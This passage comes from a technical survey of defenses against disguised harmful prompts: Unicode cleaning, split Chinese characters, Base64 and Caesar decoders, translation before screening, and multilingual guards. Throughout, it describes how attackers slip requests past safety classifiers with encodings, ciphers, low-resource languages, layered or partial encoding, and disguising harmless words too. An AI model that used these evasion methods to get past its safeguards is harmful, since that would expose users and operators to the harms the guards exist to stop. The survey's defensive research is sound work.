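A look-alike table that replaces characters with similar Latin letters does the most damage to people who write in the alphabets being replaced. In translit's documentation, the guardrail pipeline turns "Москва", the Russian name for Moscow, into "mocĸвa", which mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters and isn't a word in any language. Filters that keep only ASCII characters do even more damage, reducing the Russian greeting "Привет мир" to a single space. A guard that received only that space would have nothing to flag, even if the original had been a harmful request.

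A more careful program could replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. UTS #39 provides a test for this, which looks up the writing systems each character is used in and checks whether all the characters in the word have one in common. "Librаry" with a Cyrillic "а" fails the test, so the program would repair it, but it would leave "Москва" unchanged because that word passes. The Consortium notes that someone can also write "scope" entirely in Cyrillic letters, and this version passes too. The program could usually catch it by looking for a lone Cyrillic word in English prose, but that would require a rule for whole sentences.

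Deleting invisible characters can also change what people wrote. Persian uses a zero-width non-joiner to stop two letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium gives two Persian words that differ only by this character, one meaning "names" and the other "a letter". The Malayalam word for eyewitness is misspelt without the non-joiner, and the usual spelling of Sri Lanka in Sinhala needs the related zero-width joiner. Hindi sometimes uses both characters to control how consonants combine.

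UTS #39 therefore suggests allowing these characters only where they can change how the text looks, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect, or after the sign that Indian scripts use to join consonants. A non-joiner in the middle of an English word meets neither condition, so a program can delete it safely. The rules are for names, such as web addresses, but they would work in longer text too.

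Deleting zero-width spaces does less damage. They mark possible line breaks in Thai, Khmer and other languages written without spaces between words. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans the text of scanned books, removes them because scanning software inserts them inconsistently. Deleting invisible characters does more damage to emoji, as it does to Persian. The emoji for a woman at a computer is a woman and a laptop linked by a joiner, so deleting the joiner produces two separate pictures.

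NFKC can also change the meaning of text. For example, it turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. The Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because some differences of style carry meaning, especially in mathematics. *Data interference* (2025), a study of homoglyphs and emoji in text collections for language research, still uses NFKC but suggests storing the lost details separately.

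NFKC never changes plain ASCII, so it leaves most program code intact, but the other steps can damage it. Collapsing repeated spaces destroys the indentation that marks a Python program's structure, and reversing leetspeak turns a variable called "x1" into "xi".

Most of these problems affect the answer, so the simplest way to avoid them is to clean a copy for the guard and send the original to the target. translit's documentation recommends this, and *Institutional Books* similarly uses a heavily normalized version of scanned books to find duplicate passages, but never stores it. A guard that receives only the cleaned copy could still misread Russian or Persian, so it makes sense to screen both versions. The second check is often unnecessary because the two versions are identical. For example, the 47-pair table altered only 60 of RAID's 2,160 untouched documents. Russian or Greek traffic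 would trigger the second check far more often, unless the program replaced look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets.

### Chinese characters in pieces

The tables discussed so far mostly restore Latin letters, but writers can also disguise Chinese characters by splitting them into parts. Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. For example, 加 ("add") contains 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"), so a writer can type 力口 and expect readers to see 加. The writer can also use カロ, two Japanese letters that look almost the same.

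A table of Cyrillic and Greek letters has no entry for either version, and NFKC doesn't change them. Even a table that converted the Japanese letters to Chinese characters would leave two where there should be one. The program would then have to guess whether to join them, because both are ordinary characters that can appear side by side. Repairing spaces involves the same sort of guess, but with thousands fewer possible combinations.

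In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well large language models handle such text. They took 980 Chinese texts from three existing collections of abusive and harmless posts and marked the words, such as insults, that decided each text's label. They then disguised only those words, only the surrounding words, or both, using either Chinese parts or look-alikes from other scripts. For 157 of the texts, they matched the number of replaceable characters in the deciding and surrounding words, so that disguising the deciding words would not impair the models more simply because it changed more characters.

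Two annotators who were shown the disguised characters without context identified the originals 99.13% of the time. But the 12 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more errors on the disguised texts than on the originals. Across 176,916 comparisons, the share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and false alarms on other texts rose by 4.7 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, but this understates how unstable their decisions became, because the models also got some texts right that they had previously got wrong. They kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text.

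Models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when Wang and colleagues disguised the words that determine the decision, 81.6% when they disguised the surrounding words, and 68.3% when they disguised both. An attacker who wants to hide an insult therefore benefits from disguising harmless words too.

Warning the models about disguised characters barely helped. On the 157 balanced texts, it raised the share of correct decisions they kept from 76.2% to 77.6% for look-alikes from other scripts, and from 83.6% to 84.6% for characters split into Chinese parts. Giving the models a picture of the text helped with the look-alikes but often made the split characters harder to handle. A picture preserves the shapes, which helps when カロ stands for 力口, but the model must still put the parts back together.

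Wang and colleagues did not test small guard models or a cleaning step, so it is unknown how much a table for Chinese characters would help. Even a program that restored every character would leave many errors, because the models agreed with the reference labels only about 65% of the time on the undisguised versions of the balanced texts.

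## Decoding known ciphers with fixed rules

A Unicode table replaces unusual characters one at a time, but enciphered text may not contain any. Base64 and the Caesar cipher both produce mostly ordinary letters, so a program has to identify the cipher and then decode the whole message. For a well-known cipher, this takes a few lines of code, and if it works, the safety classifier receives the original message.

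Yang and colleagues built DecipherGuard on this idea while working with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer assistant runs on a language model. They placed three decoders in front of Llama Guard 3 and fine-tuned the guard.

### How DecipherGuard decodes a prompt

The program first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If this works, it passes the result to the guard and skips the other decoders. Otherwise, a language detector that covers 75 languages checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, which attackers have used because guards trained mainly on English handle it badly. If the prompt is in Zulu, the program sends it to Google's translation service and gives the guard the English version. The program treats anything else as a possible Caesar cipher.

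Suppose someone shifts every letter of the library sentence three places forward in the alphabet, so that T becomes W and a becomes d. The program isn't given the size of the shift, so it tries every possible shift.

| Places moved back | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wkh oleudub rshqv dw qlqh. |
| 1 | Vjg nkdtcta qrgpu cv pkpg. |
| 2 | Uif mjcsbsz pqfot bu ojof. |
| 3 | The library opens at nine. |
| 4 | Sgd khaqzqx nodmr zs mhmd. |

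A Caesar cipher has only 26 possible shifts, including no shift at all. If the language detector identifies the third shift as English, for example, the guard receives that decoded sentence. If a prompt is already in English, the detector should choose the unshifted text, and the guard should receive the prompt unchanged.

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of this search. In the prose, the program makes all 26 versions from the original text and keeps the one most like English. In the pseudocode, it stops at the first version that the detector labels English. The pseudocode also overwrites the text at every step, so each shift starts from the previous result. It moves the letters by 0 places, then 1, then 2 more, then 3 more, for total shifts of 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on. Because the alphabet wraps around after 26 letters, these totals repeat, and only 14 of the 26 possible shifts ever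 come up. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would still decode the sentence above, but not one shifted by four places.

The pseudocode also fails to set the guard's input when no version of the prompt looks English. This could happen with a harmless prompt in French, which is neither Base64 nor Zulu and may not resemble English at any shift. The method described in the paper's prose would still pick a version, most likely the original French. These problems may just be slips in the write-up of a working program, but anyone who builds a decoder from the paper should follow the prose description.

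### What the decoders added

Yang and colleagues took 1,879 harmful requests from four public test sets and disguised each one in ten ways, for a total of 18,790 prompts. Only three of the disguises were encodings: Base64, a Caesar cipher and Zulu. Five were templates such as role-play scripts, and two hid the request in a programming task. They kept 80% of the disguised prompts for testing. For harmless traffic, they used 2,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training language models to follow instructions.

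The gains on the three encodings were large.

| Encoding | Blocked by Llama Guard 3 | Blocked by DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

The right-hand column shows results for the full system, including the fine-tuning, and decoding can't account for all of the improvement. A perfect decoder would give Llama Guard the original requests, and Llama Guard blocked only 81.64% of those in plaintext. The remaining 17 points for Base64 presumably come from the fine-tuning.

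The decoders in the table also appear to differ in reliability. The Base64 and Caesar prompts contain the same requests, so if both decoders always worked, the guard would receive the same text and block the same share. The 14-point gap probably means that the shift search failed on a fair number of prompts. Base64 either decodes into readable text or it doesn't, while the shift search depends on a language detector's guess, which is less dependable for short messages. Zulu prompts can fail at two steps, because the detector must recognize the language and the translation must then keep the request's meaning.

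To separate the effects of the decoders and the fine-tuning, the team tested the guard with each part removed. Their combined score, explained below, can also be used to estimate the false alarms.

| System | Block rate on all ten disguises | Combined score | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% | 75.88% | 0.13% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | 87.26% | 0.11% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 95.64% | 0.9% |
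| With both | 94.05% | 96.44% | 1.1% |

Decoding alone raised the block rate by 18.58 points. This is a smaller gain than fine-tuning produced, but decoding can only help with three of the ten disguises. If it had raised all three to the plaintext rate of 81.64% and left the other seven unchanged, the overall gain would have been about 20.5 points. The decoders therefore achieved about nine tenths of the gain possible without a better guard.

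Fine-tuning alone did better overall, and part of its gain must have come from encoded prompts. Even if the fine-tuned guard blocked every prompt in the other seven groups, it would have had to block at least 74% of the encoded ones to average 92.31%, compared with 13% before fine-tuning. It had no decoder and only about 94 training examples of each disguise, which seems far too few to teach a model to read a cipher. The guard more likely learned to block anything that looks like a cipher.

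Adding the decoders to the fine-tuned guard raised its block rate by only 1.74 points. The decoders are still worth keeping because they let the guard classify an encoded prompt by its content, which matters when some encoded prompts are harmless.

### Did decoding cause false alarms?

Yang and colleagues don't list false alarms for each version of the system. They report a combined score instead:

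combined score = √(block rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guard blocks. Since the paper gives the other two numbers, a reader can solve for it:

false alarm rate = 1 − (combined score)² ÷ block rate

For the guard with decoding, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.8726² ÷ 0.7623, or about 0.11%. That is two or three of the 2,000 harmless prompts, the same as without decoding, so the decoders added practically no false alarms. Fine-tuning raised the number to about 18, and the full system had about 22. These rates are still low, but they don't fit the paper's claim that DecipherGuard reduces false alarms, at least compared with plain Llama Guard.

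A figure in awsm-research's *DecipherGuard (Replication Package)*, the team's own code and data, conflicts with this calculation. It gives the guard with decoding a combined score of 0.67 instead of 0.87. With the same block rate, this would mean that the guard blocked about 40% of harmless prompts. A misprint seems much more likely, because the full system contains the same decoders and its score in both sources implies only 1 or 2% false alarms.

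But the test was almost certain to produce a good result for decoding. Alpaca's instructions are mostly ordinary English, so they aren't valid Base64 or Zulu, and they look most like English before any shift. The decoders should therefore have returned nearly every prompt unchanged, which would leave the guard's verdict unchanged too. The result does show that the shift search rarely garbles ordinary English, which matters for a program that runs on every message. It can't show what happens to a programmer's Base64 string, a Zulu speaker's question about a toll bill or a puzzle in a Caesar cipher.

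With the decoders alone, there is little reason to expect trouble with the first and last of these. If a harmless Base64 message decodes correctly, the guard receives a harmless English sentence. A failed decoding is more worrying, because a fine-tuned guard then receives text in a form it may have learned to block regardless of content.

Testing this would require harmless prompts in the same encodings as the harmful ones. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents, pairs each risky example in its list of disguises with a harmless one. The harmless examples include a request to decode a Base64 message that reads "Hello World", a question about why web addresses write a space as "%20", and a question about nearby restaurants with no spaces between the words. Another asks about an order numbered A7B3D, which a program could mistake for a word with random characters inserted.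 A guard that blocks the risky examples and allows the harmless ones must be using more than the format.

### The cost in time

The decoders added 37.7 milliseconds, or 11%, to the guard's 333 milliseconds. The shift search took 37 milliseconds, Base64 took 0.2 and Zulu took 0.5. The guard ran on a consumer graphics card and the decoders on an ordinary processor.

These are medians over all 22,669 prompts, most of which were in plain English, so a median of 37 milliseconds means that typical English prompts went through a long search. Under the pseudocode, they would have stopped at the first check and taken about as long as the Zulu check. The working program therefore probably tries every shift, as the prose describes. Skipping the search for prompts already in English would cut the delay to about a millisecond for most users, but the program could then miss a few enciphered words in a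 mostly English prompt.

The median of half a millisecond shows almost nothing about how long translation takes, because only about 8% of the prompts were in Zulu and the typical prompt went through language detection alone. A Zulu prompt has to travel to Google and back. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) puts the network delay of cloud moderation services at 100 to 300 milliseconds, and if translation takes anything like as long, it is several times slower than the shift search. Translation also sends Zulu speakers' messages to an outside company, which happens to English speakers' messages only if the detector makes a mistake.

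### Decoding a fragment inside a prompt

People seldom send a bare Base64 string. They are more likely to ask a question about one:

`What does this mean: VGhlIGxpYnJhcnkgb3BlbnMgYXQgbmluZS4=`

DecipherGuard's pseudocode applies the Base64 decoder to the whole prompt. If a prompt starts with English words and then contains Base64, the decoding would probably fail, the language detector would probably classify the prompt as English, and the guard would receive the Base64 still encoded.

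Ahmed and colleagues' system, Reflex-Guard, handles this case better. It searches the prompt for fragments that look like Base64, decodes them and adds the word "DECODED". The guard then receives both the question and the decoded text, "The library opens at nine." This is useful because the danger of decoded text often depends on the words around it. A decoded list of chemicals, for example, could belong to a school exercise or to a request for a weapon.

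Deciding what counts as a fragment is difficult. The paper's formula requires only four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, which includes all the ordinary letters and digits, so words like "library" and "opens" qualify. A working version must also check something else, such as whether the decoded result is readable text, but the paper doesn't describe such a check.

After decoding, Reflex-Guard uses a model with only 33 million parameters to turn the prompt into a list of 384 numbers. A simple classifier converts these into a harm score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks prompts that score 0.25 or more. The whole process took an average of 53 or 70 milliseconds, depending on which of the paper's tables is right, and decoding took less than 0.1 milliseconds of that.

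The system caught 7 of 100 harmful Base64 requests without decoding and all 100 with it, and the average harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.63. A small model that can barely read Base64 gains a great deal from a decoder that needs almost no compute, which agrees with the DecipherGuard results. However, the harmless test prompts were again ordinary ones, taken from AlpacaEval, the same collection that supplied the classifier's harmless training prompts. The classifier might therefore give a high score to anything unlike AlpacaEval, including a prompt that contains the word "DECODED". Testing it on harmless Base64 prompts would have shown whether it does.

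The paper's other results are harder to trust. Ahmed and colleagues also tested 60 harmful requests framed as research or education. The system caught none of them at the usual threshold of 0.25, and they report that it caught all 60 at 0.03 without blocking any harmless prompt. But they also report that most of these requests scored between 0.019 and 0.023, too low to be caught at 0.03. They claim that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, which would mean no false alarms at 0.25, yet their figures for the same classifier imply that it wrongly blocked roughly 120 of 2,000 harmless prompts at that threshold. These contradictions make 0.03 a poor threshold to copy. The comparison with other guards is also weak, because the team took the competitors' figures from earlier papers instead of running those guards on the same machine.

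*Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a third system, in which a large model writes and runs a small program that decodes anything resembling Base64, splits the text into overlapping pieces and sends each piece to a screening model. This system keeps even more of the original because it carries forward both the original and the decoded text, which amounts to re-screening. In tests with three different models, it caught 92.5% to 98% of 400 attacks and blocked at most 2% of 200 harmless prompts, but it took up to three times as long as one model working alone. The design is reasonable, but there is little evidence that the Base64 decoder helps, because the attacks came from a method that rewrites jailbreak prompts automatically and the paper has no separate result for encoded ones.

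### What a fixed list misses

*Broken-Token* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for disguised text, names five common encodings: binary, Base64, the Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak. DecipherGuard decodes two of them. Of the other three, Unicode cleaning can often handle leetspeak, and a programmer could add decoders for binary and reversed text in an afternoon. An operator may as well close this gap, because Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard block almost nothing written in any common cipher.

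Adding codes to the list creates ambiguity, because the same string can be valid in several of them. "6e696e65" spells "nine" in hexadecimal, a common way of writing data with sixteen symbols, but every character in it also belongs to the Base64 alphabet. The program has to try both and keep whichever result is readable. Each new code also raises the chance that an order number or a password happens to decode into something odd. No list can be complete, because a writer can always make up a new substitution and explain it in the prompt. The list only needs codes that the target model can follow, but capable models can follow many that nobody would think to include.

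Layered codes are harder to handle than single codes. DecipherGuard applies at most one decoder to each prompt, so a message encoded twice reaches the guard still encoded once. Decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing, then running the guard on the result, works well for codes like Base64 that are recognizable in their encoded form. A Caesar cipher is recognizable only when a shift produces English. If the shifted text is itself in another code, none of the 26 shifts looks right, and the program has to try decoding every one of them further. With ten codes, there are 1,000 ways to stack three layers. An operator would need to set a limit on decoding and decide what to do with prompts that reach it.

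Partial encoding causes the opposite problem, in that too much of the prompt looks normal. If a writer encodes only the one or two words that make a request harmful, the language detector will label the whole prompt English. Reflex-Guard's search for fragments helps only with Base64, and only when the fragment is long enough, because a short encoded word is hard to distinguish from a product code.

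Many attacks contain nothing to decode. Seven of the ten disguises in the DecipherGuard test were role-play scripts, other templates or programming tasks, so fine-tuning raised the overall block rate more than decoding did. At its normal threshold, Reflex-Guard missed all 60 plain-English requests in its test that were framed as research or education. Programming tasks can become harder to catch after decoding. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues found that guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain words and 43.4% of the same requests written as code. When a language model restated the code version in prose, the guards blocked only 18 to 27%.

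An adaptive attacker would look for the widest of these gaps. DecipherGuard blocks 94.05% of attacks on average but only 76.33% of those written in Zulu, so the average overstates its protection against such an attacker. A broader decoder, such as the language model in *Blind, Not Weak*, doesn't necessarily solve this. In that study, an attacker who could choose among eleven disguises got harmful answers to 89% of requests from one target model with no defence. With the decoder and the strongest guard, the attacker still succeeded on 68%, mostly by switching to disguises that the decoder handled badly.

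## Translating everything into English

DecipherGuard translates only Zulu, but an operator could translate every language into English before the guard runs. Researchers have trained and tested guards mostly in English, so the operator would need only one good English guard and a translator. The operator could then add languages without retraining the guard. The weakness of this approach is that the guard classifies only the translation, not the original text.

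### How X-Guard works

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built such a system in *X-Guard*. A language detector sends English text straight to the guard and everything else to a translator. The translator is a version of mBART-50, which could translate 49 languages into English before the researchers extended it to 132. The guard, based on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, writes a short assessment of the English text, labels it safe or unsafe, and names the type of harm. The translator and guard together have 3.7 billion parameters, less than half as many as Llama Guard 3.

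The detector also checks for prompts that mix languages. Attackers sometimes put a harmful question between harmless ones in other languages, which can cause errors in both a guard and a translator built for one language at a time. X-Guard translates such a prompt piece by piece and passes the English result to the guard.

To train the translator, Upadhayay and Behzadan started with about 39,000 English responses that a model without safety training had written to prompts from two public collections of harmful requests. They translated these into 132 languages with Google's translation service, producing about 5 million texts, each paired with its English original. They then trained mBART to translate the texts back into English.

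### Does a translator need to have seen harmful text?

The pair suspected that existing translators had been trained on data with little harmful text and would therefore translate such text badly. This is plausible, since a translator whose training data never included a drug's slang name will probably translate the word by its ordinary meaning.

They measured translation quality with BLEU, a standard score that compares a translation with a reference version:

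BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the translation that also appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for runs of two, three and four words. The brevity penalty lowers the score of a translation shorter than the reference.

Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise, so nine in the morning is "saa tatu", literally "hour three". A careless translator might therefore write "The library opens at three" where the reference has "The library opens at nine". Four of the five words match, as do three of the four word pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two runs of four, so the BLEU score is about 67. "The library is open from nine o'clock" is a correct translation, but it scores 0 because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over many sentences,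 which evens out some of these distortions, but the score still measures shared wording, and a single mistranslated word can matter more for a guard than the rest of the sentence.

| Languages | BLEU before fine-tuning | BLEU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Already covered by mBART-50 | 22.56 | 39.72 |
| New to it | 3.62 | 19.07 |

These gains are large, though a score of 19 still means that the translations share little wording with the originals. The gains are weaker evidence for the hypothesis about harmful text. The new languages would have improved with almost any training text. In the languages mBART already covered, the model may have improved because the test texts were the same kind of response as the training texts and had also gone through Google's service. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same amount of harmless text would have shown how much the harmful content contributed.

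They also counted the edits needed to turn each translation into the reference. Even after fine-tuning, the average number of edits was over three times the length of the reference. A translation of normal length can't need that many edits, however bad it is, so some of the outputs were probably far too long. This happens when a translation model gets stuck repeating a phrase.

### 97% in English, 70% elsewhere

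For the main test, Upadhayay and Behzadan had 500 English responses translated into the other languages, for a total of about 65,000 texts. X-Guard labeled 97.20% of the English texts correctly, but only 70.38% of the texts across the 132 languages. About 55% of the texts were unsafe, so labeling every text "unsafe" would have been about 55% accurate.

Because every language had the same 500 responses, the English score shows what the guard could do with a perfect translation. The missing 27 points must have been lost in the steps before the guard. The responses may have lost some meaning when Google translated them out of English, which would have hurt any guard, and some when mBART translated them back. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They also suspect the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model gets worse at each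 language as it learns more of them, and suggest that the system detect the language and then select a specialized translator.

They also ran Llama Guard 3, which reads the original text, in the eight languages it officially supports.

| Language | X-Guard, accuracy | Llama Guard 3 8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.20% | 92.40% |
| German | 82.77% | 79.00% |
| Hindi | 84.97% | 72.80% |
| Portuguese | 81.56% | 80.20% |
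| Thai | 80.96% | 75.00% |
| French | 70.40% | 87.20% |
| Italian | 73.09% | 80.40% |
| Spanish | 70.80% | 80.60% |

X-Guard, which translates text into English first, did better than Llama Guard in four of the seven foreign languages, but its average was lower, at 77.8% against 79.3%. X-Guard's guard had the advantage of training on the same kind of responses as those in the test, labeled by the same jury of AI models. That probably explains part of its lead in English, but the loss from translation was larger than that lead.

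Surprisingly, X-Guard lost in French and Spanish, where it did far worse than in Hindi or Thai. French and Spanish are among the easiest languages to translate into English, and mBART-50 already covered both. The losses look more like a fault in this particular translator or language detector than a limit of the method, so a better translator might well reverse them.

The comparison also leaves out the languages where translation should help most, those that Llama Guard doesn't support. A smaller test covers some of these languages, using 100 mixed-language prompts in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, half of them harmful. X-Guard labeled 83% correctly and Llama Guard 62%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between the two is too wide to be luck, but all the prompts followed one template that X-Guard was built to recognize.

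### Guards trained in many languages

The obvious alternative to translation is to train the guard on many languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained guards on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations between people and chatbots.

The PolyGuard paper reports F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. On 29,000 translated test examples, PolyGuard's best model scored 87.1 at recognizing harmful requests, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. The smallest version scored 83.8 with half a billion parameters, fewer than X-Guard's translator alone. The test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, which favours PolyGuard. On a group of outside tests, its best model averaged 74.9, still ahead of Llama Guard's 61.0.

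Training in many languages doesn't remove the gap between English and other languages. On one dataset, the best PolyGuard model scored 87.9 on English text, 83.0 on translated text and 85.1 on mixed-language text. On XSafety, it fell from 72.1 in English to 35.3 in other languages, and a second set of automatically produced labels gave almost the same drop. X-Guard's 27-point loss therefore isn't unusual for text outside English, though the two systems were scored with different measures and on different languages.

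Newer guards do better. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports an average F1 of 88.7 for its 8-billion-parameter model on user prompts from two multilingual tests. On PolyGuard's own test, SingGuard scored about 88 and PolyGuard about 87, a gap that means little because each team ran its own tests. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages, SingGuard scored 89.4 and PolyGuard 83.2.

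Seventeen languages are still far fewer than 132. *CREST* (2025) tries to cover 100 by sorting them into groups of similar languages and training on one or two well-documented languages from each, 13 in all, in the hope that what the guard learns in one language carries over to the rest of its group. Guards can do much worse in languages for which they had little training text. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared Qwen Guard's verdicts with human ones on 50 prompts per language. They matched every time in Korean, 86% of the time in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. But the human judges read Korean translations of the answers, so some of the disagreement over Swahili may be due to the translation.

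Translation also works less well for rare languages, because translation models need a lot of training text. It helps most with languages that have plenty of translated text but little safety data, and does little for languages with neither.

### Reading the meaning inside the target model

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) requires neither a translator nor a separate guard. Like Anthropic's probe, its classifier uses the target model's internal activity. If the target represents a sentence and its translation in nearly the same way, a classifier trained on one language should work in others.

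To find where in the model this happens, the team gave Llama 3.3 70B the same sentences in 73 "languages", 53 natural ones and 20 ciphers. For each layer, they computed:

U-Score = average similarity of a sentence and its translation − average similarity of two unrelated sentences

Subtracting the second average matters because a layer that represented all sentences similarly would otherwise look ideal. For natural languages, the score was highest at layer 57 of 81, while for ciphers it was much lower at every layer. The team then trained a small neural network on the activity at layer 57, using 2,800 English examples and their translations into about half the languages.

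OmniGuard averaged 86.4% accuracy on six multilingual tests, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard. However, another classifier that flagged almost nothing scored close to zero on most of these tests, so they seem to contain only harmful prompts and can't reveal false alarms. The same classifier scored between 39% and 50% on four of the team's tests, so these must also include harmless text. PolyGuard beat OmniGuard on all four by roughly 1.5 to 3 points. Much of OmniGuard's lead may therefore come from flagging more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

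Its reported speed is easier to believe. It classified one set of test prompts in 0.04 seconds, while PolyGuard took 410 seconds and the next fastest guard took 4.85. The 0.04 seconds excludes the target model's own processing, but the target has to do that anyway whenever it answers.

To use OmniGuard, the operator needs access to the target's internal activity, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. OmniGuard also tends to be less accurate in languages in which the target performs poorly. This may be tolerable, since the target is also less likely to give a useful harmful answer in those languages.

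### Why protection weakens outside English

Translation can fix the problem only if the language causes it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the possible causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They gave 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 combinations of well-known chat models and settings, and collected 1.9 million responses. They measured whether the models themselves refused, so their results apply to guards only indirectly.

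They adapted a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty:

P(safe response) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket describes the model, with θ for its general safety and δ for how much safer or less safe it is in a particular language. The second bracket describes the difficulty, with β for the prompt in English, γ for the language as a whole, and τ for any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

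Suppose α is 1 and the first bracket exceeds the second by 2. The probability of a safe response is then about 88%. If the prompt has a τ of 1 in Swahili, the difference shrinks to 1 and the probability falls to 73%, even though the model's general safety and the general difficulty of Swahili are unchanged.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few bad translations had large effects. Among the 50 most extreme cases that native speakers had rated, Zhang, Patel and colleagues found 6 severe mistranslations, compared with 2 expected by chance. In one, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car".

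This doesn't contradict the X-Guard results. Native speakers found noticeable problems in only 11% of the translations they checked, so translation quality didn't vary enough to explain much. X-Guard's translator was far less reliable, and its guard didn't receive the original text. If the translator made the car mistake, the guard would approve a question about cold mornings.

Culture seems to explain some of what remains. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and judged that 12 involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch. Some referred to American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. The sample is small, and the team treats culture only as a plausible contributor. The most affected prompts also involved physical crimes such as theft more often than abstract harms such as discrimination.

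In 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 that used Grok, the models gave unsafe responses most often in English. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed a failure to understand the prompt. An operator who translates prompts into English for the guard should therefore be cautious about giving the target the translation too, because some targets might then refuse less often.

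### What the English version leaves out

A translator has to choose one meaning for an ambiguous word. The Spanish word "hierba" can mean a herb or cannabis, and if the translator writes "herb", the guard can't recover the other meaning. The opposite error is also possible, since "bomba" means both a bomb and a pump, and a gardener's question about a pump could reach the guard as a question about a bomb. A guard that reads Spanish can at least consider both meanings. *SingGuard* describes rechecking every translated example in its training data because translation "may weaken harmful intent".

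Slang and local insults are harder still, because there may be no English equivalent. A phrase that refers to a massacre or a caste can be a serious threat to people who know the reference, but its accurate English translation can sound like an ordinary remark. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that X-Guard handles slang and culture-specific harm badly. Their test couldn't measure how badly, because all of its texts were originally written in English.

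Many people also write their language in an alphabet other than its usual one. A Hindi speaker might type "Pustakalay nau baje khulta hai" ("The library opens at nine"). If the language detector has mostly seen Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, it may mistake this for English or another language, and X-Guard would then skip the translation or get it wrong. Guards trained on many languages can have the same gap. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a recent multilingual guard, instructs its translation system to write Hindi in Devanagari, "never Romanized Hinglish". Real conversations, like those in PolyGuard's training data, are a better source of such spellings.

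Some evidence suggests that careful translation loses little. Kumar and colleagues asked people fluent in each of 16 languages to label 50 English texts and their translations as harmful or safe. The majority labels for the two versions agreed almost perfectly (0.94, where 1 is complete agreement). But the same people judged both versions, so they may have repeated their first verdict. The texts were also, again, originally in English. Different people agreed much less (0.46), which suggests that many of the texts were borderline in any language.

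An operator could reduce these losses by screening the original text with a multilingual guard and the translation with an English guard, but would then have to handle false alarms from both.

### Who bears the errors

X-Guard's errors fall mostly on people who don't write in English.

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts that passed | 4% | 35% |
| Safe texts that X-Guard flagged | 1% | 23% |

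Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a day in languages other than English, and 100 of them are harmful. At these rates, X-Guard would block 65 of the harmful messages and almost 2,300 harmless ones. With the same traffic in English, it would block 96 harmful messages and about 100 harmless ones. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because the safe texts in the test were responses to harmful prompts and so resembled harmful text more than most everyday messages do. The difference between the languages would remain. People who write in other languages would also wait longer for an answer, since English text skips the translator.

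An average over 132 languages can hide much worse results in a few, so an operator should test each language separately. *MrGuard* (2025) uses a check called cross-lingual consistency, the share of prompts that get the same verdict in English and in another language. This check doesn't require new safety labels, but a guard that makes the same mistake in both languages will still look consistent.

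An attacker doesn't need to speak the language that the guard handles worst, because a free translation service can translate the prompt into it and the answer back into English. Missed harms in that language therefore put everyone at risk, while false alarms affect only the people who speak it.

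## Refusing text that looks encoded

Decoders and translators help only with the encodings and languages they were built for. An operator can instead test whether a prompt looks like ordinary language, and refuse it or ask for plain text if it doesn't. This test has to be a separate step, because common guards rarely block text for its format alone.

### Perplexity filters

Tests of this kind for chat models date from 2023, when researchers had just shown that a program could find strings of gibberish that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. People don't write such strings, so a language model assigns them very low probability.

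A language model processes text in fragments called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually followed. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used the standard formula:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

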